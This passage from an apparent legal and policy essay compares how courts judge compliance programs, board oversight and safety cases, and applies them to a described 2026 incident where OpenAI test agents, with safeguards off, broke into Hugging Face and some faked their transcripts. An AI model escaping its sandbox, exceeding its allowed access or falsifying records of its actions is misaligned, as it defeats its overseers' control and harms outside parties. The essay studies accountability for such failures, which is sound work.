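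In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted a single enforcement policy for all its criminal cases against companies. Companies that report their own misconduct may avoid charges entirely, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). They still have to find and address the root cause and have an effective compliance program, as Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First Ever Department Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* notes. A program may help a company most by finding the crime early enough for the company to report it.

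On 3 December, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for judging compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence", its term for advanced AI (Compliance Week, *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance*, 2026). The department issued the guidance with a task force it had set up a month earlier to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026). Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force, urged companies to limit the authority of their AI agents, monitor them in real time and welcome independent testing.

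Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026) reports that the nine-page memo calls for companies to have rigorous internal controls and to detect and fix problems quickly. The memo also states that the department will not be a "general regulator" of AI. It came out five months after the break-in, so it is a poor guide to what OpenAI should have known in July. It will matter more for the next developer that has such a failure, especially because prosecutors already expect companies to learn from misconduct elsewhere in their industry (WLF, 2026). A developer that loses control of its agents in 2027 will have to explain what it changed after reading about the OpenAI incident.

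### Harassment at work

American courts weigh preventive policies at trial when an employee sues over harassment. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, both decided in 1998, the Supreme Court held employers liable for harassment by supervisors but allowed them a defence only if the supervisor did not fire or demote the victim or take similar official action. The employer must prove that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the complaints procedure or avoid the harm in some other way.

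Boca Raton had a policy against harassment but still lost the suit brought by Beth Ann Faragher, a lifeguard. The city had never distributed the policy to its beach staff, and nobody at city hall kept track of what the beach supervisors were doing. The policy also did not assure employees that they could complain to someone other than the supervisor who was harassing them. The court decided on these facts that the city had not taken reasonable care, without sending the case back for more evidence.

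Someone investigating an AI developer could look for the same faults by asking whether the safety rules reached the researchers running the tests, and whether an engineer could report a danger to someone other than the manager whose deadline was at risk. These questions are easier to answer than whether the program was good overall, and the answers depend less on hindsight.

The second half of the defence is hard to apply to AI developers because it depends on what the victim did. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's employee and had no complaints procedure to use before the attack. A developer might try this argument against a customer who ignored a warning and kept using a faulty agent, but it could hardly use it against a stranger.

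Employment law also shows how a defence based on policies can go wrong. The sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues studied decades of federal discrimination cases and found that judges increasingly took the existence of policies and grievance procedures as a sign of fair treatment, often without examining whether they worked. This gave employers a reason to adopt procedures that looked good in court. AI developers would have the same incentive if courts gave them credit just for having a safety framework and a committee.

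### Bribery and fraud in the United Kingdom

British law allows a program to be a complete defence to some crimes. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone who performs services for it pays a bribe to win it business. It can escape conviction by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent this. Official guidance from 2011 sets out six principles:

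- procedures in proportion to the risk
- commitment from top management
- risk assessment
- checks on business partners
- communication and training
- monitoring and review.

The guidance states that no procedures can prevent all bribery. But the word "adequate" is hard to apply to procedures that have just failed, and some lawyers feared that courts would treat the failure as proof that the procedures were inadequate. A House of Lords committee that reviewed the act in 2019 concluded that "adequate" should mean no more than "reasonable in all the circumstances".

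The best-known contested case involved Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment company with about 30 employees. Its managing director had arranged bribes to win contracts worth £6 million. In 2014, a new chief executive discovered suspicious payments, blocked the last bribe, dismissed the people involved and reported it to the police, but prosecutors still charged the company.

Skansen argued that its procedures were proportionate for a small company working from one open-plan office. It had general policies on honesty, several people had to approve payments, and its contracts prohibited bribery. It also argued that employees did not need a long document to know that bribery was wrong. The prosecution pointed out that Skansen had no specific policy on bribery, had nobody responsible for compliance, and had kept no record of telling staff about the new act or training them on it. In 2018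 a jury convicted the company. It was dormant and had no money by then, so the judge imposed no punishment.

Juries do not give reasons, and the verdict does not bind other courts. The company's weakest point, however, was probably its lack of dated evidence. It could describe how the office had worked, but had little from before the bribes to show that anybody had thought about preventing them. Its good behaviour afterwards did not establish the defence, which concerns the procedures in place when the bribery happened. American prosecutors would have given the same behaviour a lot of weight when deciding whether to charge. Large British companies usually settle bribery cases instead of going to trial, so the courts have had few chances to explain what "adequate" means.

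Since 1 September 2025, large companies have also been guilty of an offence if an employee or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit the company. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 counts a company as large if it meets at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, and assets above £18 million. The company has a defence if its prevention procedures were "reasonable in all the circumstances", or if it was reasonable to have none. The Home Office's guidance has six principles much like those for bribery, and says it will rarely be reasonable for a company not to have assessed the risk. Whether a company followed the guidance does not by itself determine whether it is guilty.

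The offence covers only fraud committed since that date, so the courts have had little time to interpret it. The Serious Fraud Office has revised its guidance on evaluating programs and stresses a proactive approach, according to Ethena's *Quarterly Compliance Round-up* (2026).

This offence could apply to an AI developer. Suppose a sales manager tells British customers that a model has passed its safety tests, knowing that it has not, and wins contracts as a result. The manager has probably committed fraud, and a large developer would be guilty too unless it could prove that its procedures were reasonable. It might show that someone outside the sales team had to check every safety claim before a customer saw it.

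### Impregilo and the Italian defence

Italy has the most detailed law on judging a program after it has failed. Legislative Decree 231 of 2001 makes companies liable for listed crimes that their people commit in the company's interest or for its benefit. The list has grown over the years and includes breaking into computer systems. If a senior manager committed the crime, the company escapes liability by proving four things:

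- Before the crime, it had adopted and effectively implemented a program suited to preventing crimes of that kind.
- An independent supervisory body was responsible for checking that the program worked and that people followed it.
- The manager got around the program by fraud.
- The supervisory body did not neglect its duties.

When a more junior employee commits the crime, prosecutors generally have to show that poor management or supervision made it possible. They cannot show this if the company had effectively implemented a suitable compliance program beforehand.

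In the leading case, the chairman and managing director of Impregilo, a construction company, misled the stock market in the early 2000s by altering figures in press releases that the responsible staff had prepared. A judge in Milan acquitted the company in 2009 because it had a suitable compliance program, and an appeals court agreed. In a judgment published in 2014, the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, overturned the acquittal. It criticised the program because the supervisory body had no real control over the final text of a press release and could not publicly express disagreement with it. The Milan appeals court acquitted the company again, and a different panel of the Court of Cassation made the acquittal final in a judgment published in 2022.

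Under the 2022 judgment, the judge has to imagine being in the company's position before the crime and decide, with the knowledge available then, whether the program was suited to preventing that kind of crime. The crime does not prove that the program was unsuitable. To find against the company, the judge has to identify a specific fault in the program and determine whether a better program would have prevented the crime or made it less likely. If the program followed an industry code, the judge also has to explain why the code was not good enough. The court did not expect the supervisory body to check every statement by the company's top managers, and it treated the managers' alteration of the press releases as a fraudulent evasion of the program.

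This is close to the test negligence law is supposed to apply, but spelled out much more clearly. Merely telling a judge to imagine the time before the crime may not help much, since a similar instruction made almost no difference to the mock jurors in Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment. The duty to name the missing precaution and give written reasons is probably more useful, because an appeals court can check the reasoning. Outcomes can still be uncertain, as two panels of the same court disagreed about the same program, and the company waited almost two decades for a final answer.

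### Comparing the four

| Law | What a good program can achieve | Who has to prove it | Which date counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal criminal law | Prosecutors may not charge; a judge may reduce the fine | In practice, the company | For the fine, the time of the offence; for charging, also the day of the decision |
| US harassment law | Defeats the claim if the victim unreasonably failed to use it and the supervisor took no official action against them | The employer | Before the harassment, and while it could still be corrected |
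| UK bribery and fraud offences | Acquittal | The company | The time of the offence |
| Italy's Decree 231 | Acquittal | The company, for crimes by senior managers; mostly the prosecution, for crimes by others | Before the offence |

None of these laws treats the failure as conclusive proof that the program was inadequate. Each also requires evidence that the program operated in practice, which the defendants that lost tended to lack: Western International did not enforce its instructions, Boca Raton did not give its policy to its beach staff, and Skansen had almost nothing in writing. British workplace safety law also puts the burden of proof on the employer, but its test of what was reasonably practicable is stricter.

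The Italian method is the best of the four for judging an AI developer. It sets a date, requires a specific fault and connects that fault to the harm. In OpenAI's case, one might say that the company should have cut the hacking tests off from the shared service before 7 July, then ask whether that step was reasonable given what its staff knew and whether it would have made the break-in less likely. This is much more useful than asking whether OpenAI had a good safety program.

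### A rogue employee and a rogue model

Nearly all of these laws require a person to have committed a wrong. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit the crime that the developer would need a defence against. Prosecutors would have to find someone at the company who had the required state of mind, such as an engineer who knowingly let the agents attack an outside system. If nobody did, most of these offences would not apply, however bad the compliance program was. The case law on compliance programs is therefore mainly useful as an analogy for harm done by a model itself.

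Some of this carries over well to AI developers. A written instruction to a model not to use the internet is like the hotel managers' instruction to their purchasing agent. It is some precaution, but a developer that relied on it would have to show that it had also enforced the instruction in ways that matched the risk.

Discipline and training carry over less well from employees to AI models. An employee usually knows that price-fixing is illegal and fears losing the job or going to prison, so clear rules and occasional checks can prevent much of it. A developer can train a model to behave better, but it cannot assume that the model has learned the intended rule. A model's good record on ordinary tasks also reveals little about what it will do in an unusual situation. A program that would be adequate for 1,200 employees could be inadequate for 1,200 agents running on the same model, because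 a fault in one is likely to be in all.

A developer should be able to use the Italian excuse of fraudulent evasion only if its agents defeated controls that it had designed for a deceptive model and tested against one. This is the excuse a developer would find most tempting. Some of the July agents faked their own transcripts, and OpenAI could argue that they deceived it as Impregilo's managers had deceived their company. But Impregilo could hardly have operated without trusting its chairman to some extent, and the criminal law could punish him personally. OpenAI, by contrast, chose to give its agents a hacking test with some safeguards switched off. When a model's task is to find ways around security, evasion is one of the main risks the compliance program has to control.

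Testing is also where a developer has an advantage over an ordinary employer. A hotel cannot put its purchasing agent through 10,000 simulated negotiations to see how often he breaks the rules, but a developer can do something similar with a model and can try to defeat its own monitors. The results may mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Even so, a developer that says nobody fully understands its model has good reason to test its controls more, give its agents less access and stop them sooner. If it did none of these things, its lack of understanding should count against the program.

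## Judging the board's oversight

A company can pay heavily for poor safety measures even if its directors are not personally liable. Shareholders who blame the directors can sue them on the company's behalf to recover the money it lost. Lawyers call these suits *Caremark* claims, after a 1996 decision. Delaware law governs most of the suits involving large American companies because most of those companies, including OpenAI, are incorporated there.

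### What shareholders have to prove

Delaware courts start from the business judgment rule. They presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company, and they do not second-guess a decision because it turned out badly. In an oversight case, shareholders have to overcome this presumption by showing bad faith in one of two ways:

- The directors utterly failed to set up any system for reporting and controlling the risk.
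- They had a system but consciously failed to use it, for example by ignoring a warning sign that plainly called for action.

Either way, the directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their duty. Zurn (2026) explains in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that even gross negligence is not enough.

This is the corporate test that best protects defendants against hindsight bias. A Delaware judge mainly has to establish what the directors knew and whether they tried to deal with it, and minutes and board papers from before the accident can often settle this. In a negligence case, the court has to judge what the company should have foreseen.

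Because the claim belongs to the company, shareholders must also usually allege specific facts showing that at least half the board could not decide impartially whether to sue. Most of the leading decisions concern this early requirement, so they rest on allegations and do not establish what the directors did.

### *Caremark*, *Stone* and *Citigroup*

Caremark, a health care company, pleaded guilty to mail fraud over payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and paid about $250 million in all. Its shareholders sued the directors and settled for little more than some governance changes. Chancellor William Allen approved the settlement in 1996 because the claims were very weak. The board had received advice that the payments were lawful, and the company had an ethics guide, staff training and audits.

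Delaware's Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions linked to a Ponzi scheme. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit against its directors because the bank had compliance staff, training and regular reports to the board, even though these had not prevented the failure. It also classed bad-faith failures of oversight as disloyalty rather than carelessness. Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

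In *Citigroup* (2009), shareholders argued that the directors had ignored public signs of trouble, such as falling house prices and the collapse of mortgage lenders, before the bank lost billions on subprime mortgages. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, dismissed the oversight claim because the signs pointed to a worsening market rather than to wrongdoing at the bank, and a company has to take business risks to make money. A judge who knows the result can hardly tell a foolish risk from a sensible one that went wrong. *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026) reports that the court applied the same principle in a 2026 case about failed investments, *Marchner v. B. Riley Financial*.

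### Mission-critical risks

Claims became easier to bring after a listeria outbreak at Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, killed three people in 2015. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) recounts that there was no reference to listeria in the minutes of a board meeting on 29 January 2014, although two positive laboratory results had arrived in the previous ten days. In September the board heard that a sanitation audit had gone well. Managers decided whether to tell the directors about food safety. According to JD Supra, the Supreme Court held that leaving this to managers' discretion is not enough when compliance is "essential and mission critical".

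A mission-critical risk is therefore one so central to the business that the board must make a good-faith effort to monitor it specifically, rather than only overseeing risk in general. Blue Bell sold only ice cream, but the courts soon applied the idea to much larger companies.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Zurn (2021) let shareholders proceed on both branches of the test in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. They alleged that Boeing's audit committee dealt with financial risk and never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX, and that employees had no way to bring safety complaints to the board. After the first crash, the directors waited 25 days to hold a conference call, which was optional and had no minutes. At their December meeting, they allotted five minutes to a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters.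 In February they decided to delay any investigation, and the second aircraft crashed two weeks later.

Boeing settled the case for $237.5 million and agreed to reform its board. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew off another Boeing aircraft at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts during a repair and not replaced them. Shareholders sued again, and the same judge dismissed this suit in August 2026.

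| | Blue Bell before the 2015 outbreak (alleged) | Boeing before April 2019 (alleged) | Boeing in 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety committee | None | None | Yes, with at least 23 meetings in two and a half years |
| Safety on the board's agenda | No regular discussion | Not a regular item | Every meeting |
| Reports to the board | At managers' discretion | At managers' discretion, mostly about production and finance | Regular, with significant incidents normally within 24 hours |
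| Bad news | Listeria results did not reach the board | Employees' complaints did not reach the board | The board heard about persistent defects and poor records |
| Ruling | Suit could proceed | Suit could proceed | Suit dismissed |

### The decisions of 2025 and 2026

The second Boeing decision shows how hard the second branch is to prove, though it changed neither branch. The shareholders filled 95 pages with reports the board had received about inexperienced workers, defective parts and other problems, and called nearly all of them red flags. Zurn agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". She held that a red flag must clearly signal a violation of the law or impending serious harm, and must be closely connected to the harm that followed. Many of the reports described ordinary business risks or problems unrelated to the door plug.

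Zurn's reading of one report was generous to the directors. The directors learned from it that workers had wrongly certified manufacturing steps at a steady rate since 2021, and that efforts to reduce the rate had not yet brought meaningful improvement. The removal of the door plug's bolts had also gone unrecorded. A jury deciding whether Boeing took reasonable care could well consider the report an important warning. Zurn considered it a sign that management was working on the problem, which was enough to protect the directors from a finding of bad faith.

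Courts still allow some claims under the first branch. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery ruled on claims against the leaders of Teligent, a bankrupt drug maker, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026). Sidley (2026) reports that the court dismissed the claim that the directors had ignored red flags, but allowed the claim that they had no adequate reporting system. The court also let red-flag claims proceed against two officers because of their internal communications. If executives don't pass warnings on to the board, they may be liable for ignoring the warnings, and the directors may be liable for having no system to report them to the board.

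The first trial of an oversight claim, in the Blue Bell case, ended in late March 2026. The former chief executive testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports and that the board met monthly and kept detailed minutes (Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026)). The vice president of operations testified that this chief executive had stopped further product testing in 2011, after the company found possible listeria (Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026)). Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, because bad faith is so hard to prove.

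### Applying the test to a frontier developer

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). A court would probably accept that a frontier developer's control of its models is mission critical. It is less clear whether losing control is a legal risk or only a business risk. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had broken into, partly because no law dictated how much the company had to spend on stopping criminals.

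SB 53 gives shareholders of AI developers a better argument against directors, because a large developer that breaks its own safety framework also breaks the law. Directors who knew about a breach and let it continue could not easily defend that as a business judgment. The argument is weaker for an internal prototype that the framework may not cover.

Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to assign responsibility for mission-critical risks, make sure that problems reach them, and keep a record of what they do about them. For a frontier developer, the record should show:

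- a committee whose written remit covers internal tests as well as releases
- a fixed schedule for discussing safety, separate from product launches
- rules that oblige staff to report certain events, such as any escape from a test environment, whether or not the chief executive thinks them important
- unfavourable information, including employees' complaints and failed safeguards
- what the directors asked, what they decided and whether anyone followed it up.

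A rule like Boeing's 24-hour target might have made a difference in July. OpenAI's responders found the compromised internal service on 5 July, so the committee could have known about it by the next day, before the tests resumed. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's directors heard anything before the restart.

If the directors heard nothing, shareholders would have to rely on the first branch. OpenAI has a safety committee, so shareholders could not easily claim that it had no oversight system. Their best argument would be that the committee reviewed releases but neglected internal tests, much as Boeing's audit committee had overseen finances but neglected aircraft safety. If the directors did know, they could reply that engineers had fixed the known flaws, and after the second Boeing decision that reply would probably succeed. On the public evidence, OpenAI's directors face much less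 risk from an oversight claim than the company does from a negligence claim. Any damages from an oversight claim would go to OpenAI, not to Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general

OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, a company that has to pursue a stated public benefit as well as profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it, as Fortune (2025) reported when the company restructured in October 2025. Being a public benefit corporation does little by itself to make directors answerable for safety. Delaware's statute requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit, but it protects almost any informed and disinterested decision about that balance.

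The promises OpenAI made to get the restructuring approved are stricter. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced that Delaware would not object, after a review lasting more than a year. OpenAI's signed agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) contains these commitments:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
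- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety in "model development and deployment", and has an effective right of approval over the company's actions in this area.
- The committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and receives the safety information its directors receive.

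The first commitment, in the company's charter, removes a defence that directors elsewhere would have. If minutes showed that OpenAI's board had approved a risky test to protect revenue, they would be evidence that the directors had knowingly broken the charter. At an ordinary company, the same decision might count as a business judgment. OpenAI's directors could still argue that quick testing served the mission, which is broad enough to support many decisions.

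The second commitment makes it harder to claim that internal tests were outside the committee's remit, because testing a prototype is part of developing it. It is less clear whether the committee could halt tests, since the agreement mentions halting only releases. The attorney general can take disputes about the agreement to court in San Francisco. He would have to show that OpenAI broke the agreement, which should be easier than proving that directors acted in bad faith.

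There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, quotes testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. The coalition found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. OpenAI had promised to name a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board by late October, but had not yet done so in September. The coalition also lists the mission-only commitment as "potentially noncompliant", partly because of the July break-in. The break-in is weak evidence of noncompliance, since it does not show what the directors considered or whether anyone consulted them.

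### Whether the rule rewards paperwork

Critics can point out that Boeing's directors escaped the second suit largely because they had received so many reports. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, whose firm represented Boeing, recommend keeping detailed records showing that the board was engaged, as a defence (*Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*). Missing records can hurt directors just as much. Weil (2021) notes that in the first Boeing case, where the documents Boeing produced contained no helpful information on a point, the court inferred that none existed.

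A 2025 change to Delaware law made formal records even more important. Before suing, shareholders can now generally inspect only materials such as minutes and board papers, not directors' emails. A board could therefore appear attentive in its formal records even if its members privately ignored what they read.

The objection is right that the rule is a poor test of whether safety measures worked, but the rule is meant to decide whether directors should pay personally. Boeing itself still faced regulators, who capped its production after the door plug accident. Directors who receive reports also take on some risk, because they can no longer say they did not know. A regulator, or a court hearing a negligence claim, should give the dismissal of an oversight claim almost no weight as evidence that a developer's precautions were adequate.

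### Whether hindsight has come back

The opposite complaint is that courts became more willing to blame directors once something terrible had happened. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) describes the first Boeing ruling as one of several that followed a "corporate trauma" over product safety. Shareholders rarely sue over a missing safety committee if nothing has gone wrong, so courts mostly see the boards that were unlucky.

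Part of the reasoning in the first Boeing case supports this complaint. Zurn relied on an email in which a director, Arthur Collins, proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality and safety. She took it as evidence that the directors had known they should have such discussions. But Collins wrote it five days after the second crash, so it is much better evidence of what he had learned from the crashes than of what the board had known before them. The rest of the case depends less on hindsight. The board had no safety committee before either crash, and the first crash was an obvious warning before the second.

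The 2026 dismissal suggests that judges can resist hindsight bias, since the same judge ruled for the directors after another dramatic failure. The comparison is imperfect, because Boeing's board had improved and the harm was far smaller, with eight minor injuries instead of 346 deaths. Even a judge who sorts through the board's reports before reading about the accident has to consider the accident afterwards, because a warning counts only if it is closely connected with the harm.

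## Testing a safety case after an accident

Boeing's directors won their second case largely because safety reports had reached them regularly, and the judge did not have to decide whether the engineering was good. A safety case argues that one system is safe enough for one stated use, so anyone testing it has to judge the engineering itself. No court is known to have ruled on a safety case for an AI model, but British investigators have examined safety cases after accidents for decades.

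### Piper Alpha and the offshore rules

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas condensate leaked and exploded. Pipelines from other platforms fed the fire, and 167 people died. The operator, Occidental, had a permit system to stop anyone starting equipment under repair, but staff did not follow it properly. A consultant had also warned the company in 1987 that a large gas fire could destroy the platform's structure within 10 to 15 minutes.

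At the time, offshore safety law consisted mostly of detailed rules about equipment. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before and found little wrong. Buhl and colleagues explain that accidents in several industries between the 1960s and 1980s showed that such rules did not encourage companies to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, recommended in 1990 that each operator be required to argue that its own platform was safe. Under 1992 regulations, an operator could not run a platform unless the regulator had accepted its safety case. The operator had to show that it had identified the hazards that could cause a major accident and reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable. It also had to keep the case up to date.

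Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. We cannot tell from the offshore record whether safety cases work, because operators also made other changes after 1988, such as fitting emergency valves to pipelines.

Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise, as Cullen found when he investigated the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recounts that rail operators too often relied on outside experts to write their safety cases. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what was happening in practice.

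### The Nimrod Review

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led the best-known investigation of a failed safety case. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no fire suppression system. Haddon-Cave published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

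BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*. The documents concluded that the aircraft was acceptably safe.

That conclusion did not follow from BAE Systems' own list of hazards. The company had left 40 percent of them "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", according to the Review's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces. The two groups overlapped, and the fire hazard that destroyed XV230 was in both. At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customer the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly. Anyone at those meetings could have discovered the problem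 without hindsight by asking how many hazards were still open.

Haddon-Cave thought the whole exercise was undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as a formality. But a good record is weak evidence about rare disasters. For example, a hypothetical fleet with a one in 500,000 chance of a fatal fire in each flight hour would have a 45 percent chance of flying 400,000 hours without one. The Nimrod's record also came partly from years when crews used the aircraft less heavily and seldom refuelled it in the air.

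Better evidence about fuel leaks was available. The safety case classed them as improbable, meaning that one or two might happen in the life of the fleet. The air force's own board of inquiry found that the fleet had averaged about 40 leaks a year between 2000 and 2005. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base could have pointed this out, but Haddon-Cave says none of them helped draw up the safety case and very few knew it existed.

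The *Nimrod Review* tried to allow for hindsight. It criticised people for conduct "well below" the standards expected of them "at the time", and its strongest evidence dated from before the fire. BAE Systems had already logged the fatal hazard, and a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, four months before work on the safety case ended.

In the 2017 speech he calls the fire "inevitable" and the risks "obvious", although fuel and hot pipes had been close together in these aircraft for decades before such a fire killed anyone. Hindsight bias may have affected him despite his precautions.

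Haddon-Cave also concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss, as Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* notes. This is a finding about causation, so he could properly use hindsight to reach it. It is plausible but less certain than his finding that the work was poor, because earlier generations of engineers had also failed to act on the danger. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that he named and criticised ten people. Pennington points out that the Review was not a public inquiry with statutory powers, so these criticisms do not have the standing of a court's verdict.

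### The Boeing 737 MAX

An analysis can also fail because it is too narrow, even if the analysts take it seriously. Boeing's 737 MAX had a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply for its wings to keep lifting it. One faulty sensor could activate MCAS by mistake. Boeing's analysts considered this, but expected pilots to recognise the problem within seconds and correct it with a familiar procedure. They therefore rated the failure as less than catastrophic, and Boeing let MCAS rely on a single sensor.

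The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by making the nose drop, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the drop. On the two flights that crashed, the bad sensor data also made the control column shake and set off conflicting warnings about speed and altitude, so the pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first.

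Boeing's assumption about pilots was consistent with the regulator's guidance, which suggests its analysis was narrow rather than careless. But a congressional investigation found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the failure in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. If the analysts knew this and kept the assumption, their analysis was careless as well as narrow.

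An AI developer could easily make a similar mistake by testing a sandbox with one agent and then running 1,200 agents that share a service. The sandbox might contain each agent as well as it did in the test, but agents that exchange messages can share what they learn about the sandbox's weaknesses.

### What is reasonably practicable

British law gives investigators a stricter test than ordinary negligence. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must protect their staff, and anyone else their work affects, as far as is reasonably practicable, and failing to do so is a crime.

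The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when a mine roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith said that the mine's owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it. The owner could leave out a precaution only if this burden was grossly disproportionate to the risk, with the risk insignificant by comparison. He added that the owner had to make this calculation before the accident.

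Suppose again that a $2 million pause would prevent an escape costing $100 million. Here the $100 million must represent injuries, because the act protects people's health and safety, not their data. If the chance of an escape is 1 percent, the developer could carry on under the Hand formula. Under *Edwards* it would probably have to pause, because a cost of twice the expected benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. The courts have not fixed the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. If it were ten to one, the developer would have to pause whenever the chance of an escape was above 0.2 percent, compared with 2 percent under the Hand formula.

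The act also makes the employer prove that it could not reasonably have done more. In *R v Chargot* (2008), a farm worker died when his dumper truck tipped over, and nobody saw how it happened. The House of Lords held that prosecutors only had to prove that the employer had exposed the worker to a material risk. They did not have to identify what the employer had done wrong. The employer then had to justify its precautions. This is almost the reverse of the Italian rule, under which the judge must name a specific fault. This burden is hard on a company that thought carefully about a risk but kept no record of doing so.

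Foreseeability still matters, in two ways:

- In *R v HTM* (2006), two road workers were moving a lighting tower when it touched an overhead power cable and electrocuted them. The Court of Appeal allowed their employer to argue that it could not have foreseen what they did, because it had trained them to lower the tower first. How likely an event seemed therefore helps to decide which precautions were reasonably practicable.
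- In *R v Tangerine Confectionery* (2011), a machine in a sweet factory killed an employee who had gone into it to free a blockage. The Court of Appeal held that foreseeability of danger helps to decide whether a risk existed at all. But prosecutors did not have to show that the particular accident was foreseeable.

The act would not cover the July break-in, which injured nobody. If agents escaped from a test in Britain and disabled a hospital's equipment, prosecutors would have to prove a material risk to patients, but not that anyone could have predicted how the agents would cooperate. The developer might rely on *HTM* and argue that it had told the agents to stay inside the sandbox, but that argument would be weak because *HTM* concerned trained people who had their own lives to protect.

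### Questions for an AI safety case

These accidents and cases suggest what to ask when an AI system has failed and its developer produces a safety case:

1. Does it cover the system that failed, in the setting where it failed? A safety case for a public chatbot with its monitors running does not cover a prototype taking a hacking test with safeguards off.
2. What did the developer assume, and did anyone check? The Nimrod team assumed that the aircraft was safe, and Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly.
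3. Does each claim have its own evidence, and how many items are unfinished? An investigator should count these before reading the conclusion.
4. Which result would have shown that a claim was false, and did anyone look for it? For the Nimrod, the number of fuel leaks would have done.
5. Who tried to prove the case wrong, and how much could they see?
6. Did the developer revise it when the model, its use or the evidence changed?

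Investigators should judge a safety case from documents that existed before the failure. Haddon-Cave agreed with two safety engineers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that trying to reconstruct the safety case someone should have written years earlier is counterproductive. McDermid and Kelly also thought that a safety case should be an argument that the risks are under control, rather than that the system is safe. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" for a similar reason.

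### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is similar enough to a safety case to try these questions on it. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. That part grew out of a 2025 exercise, reported in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The 2026 report rates the risk as low.

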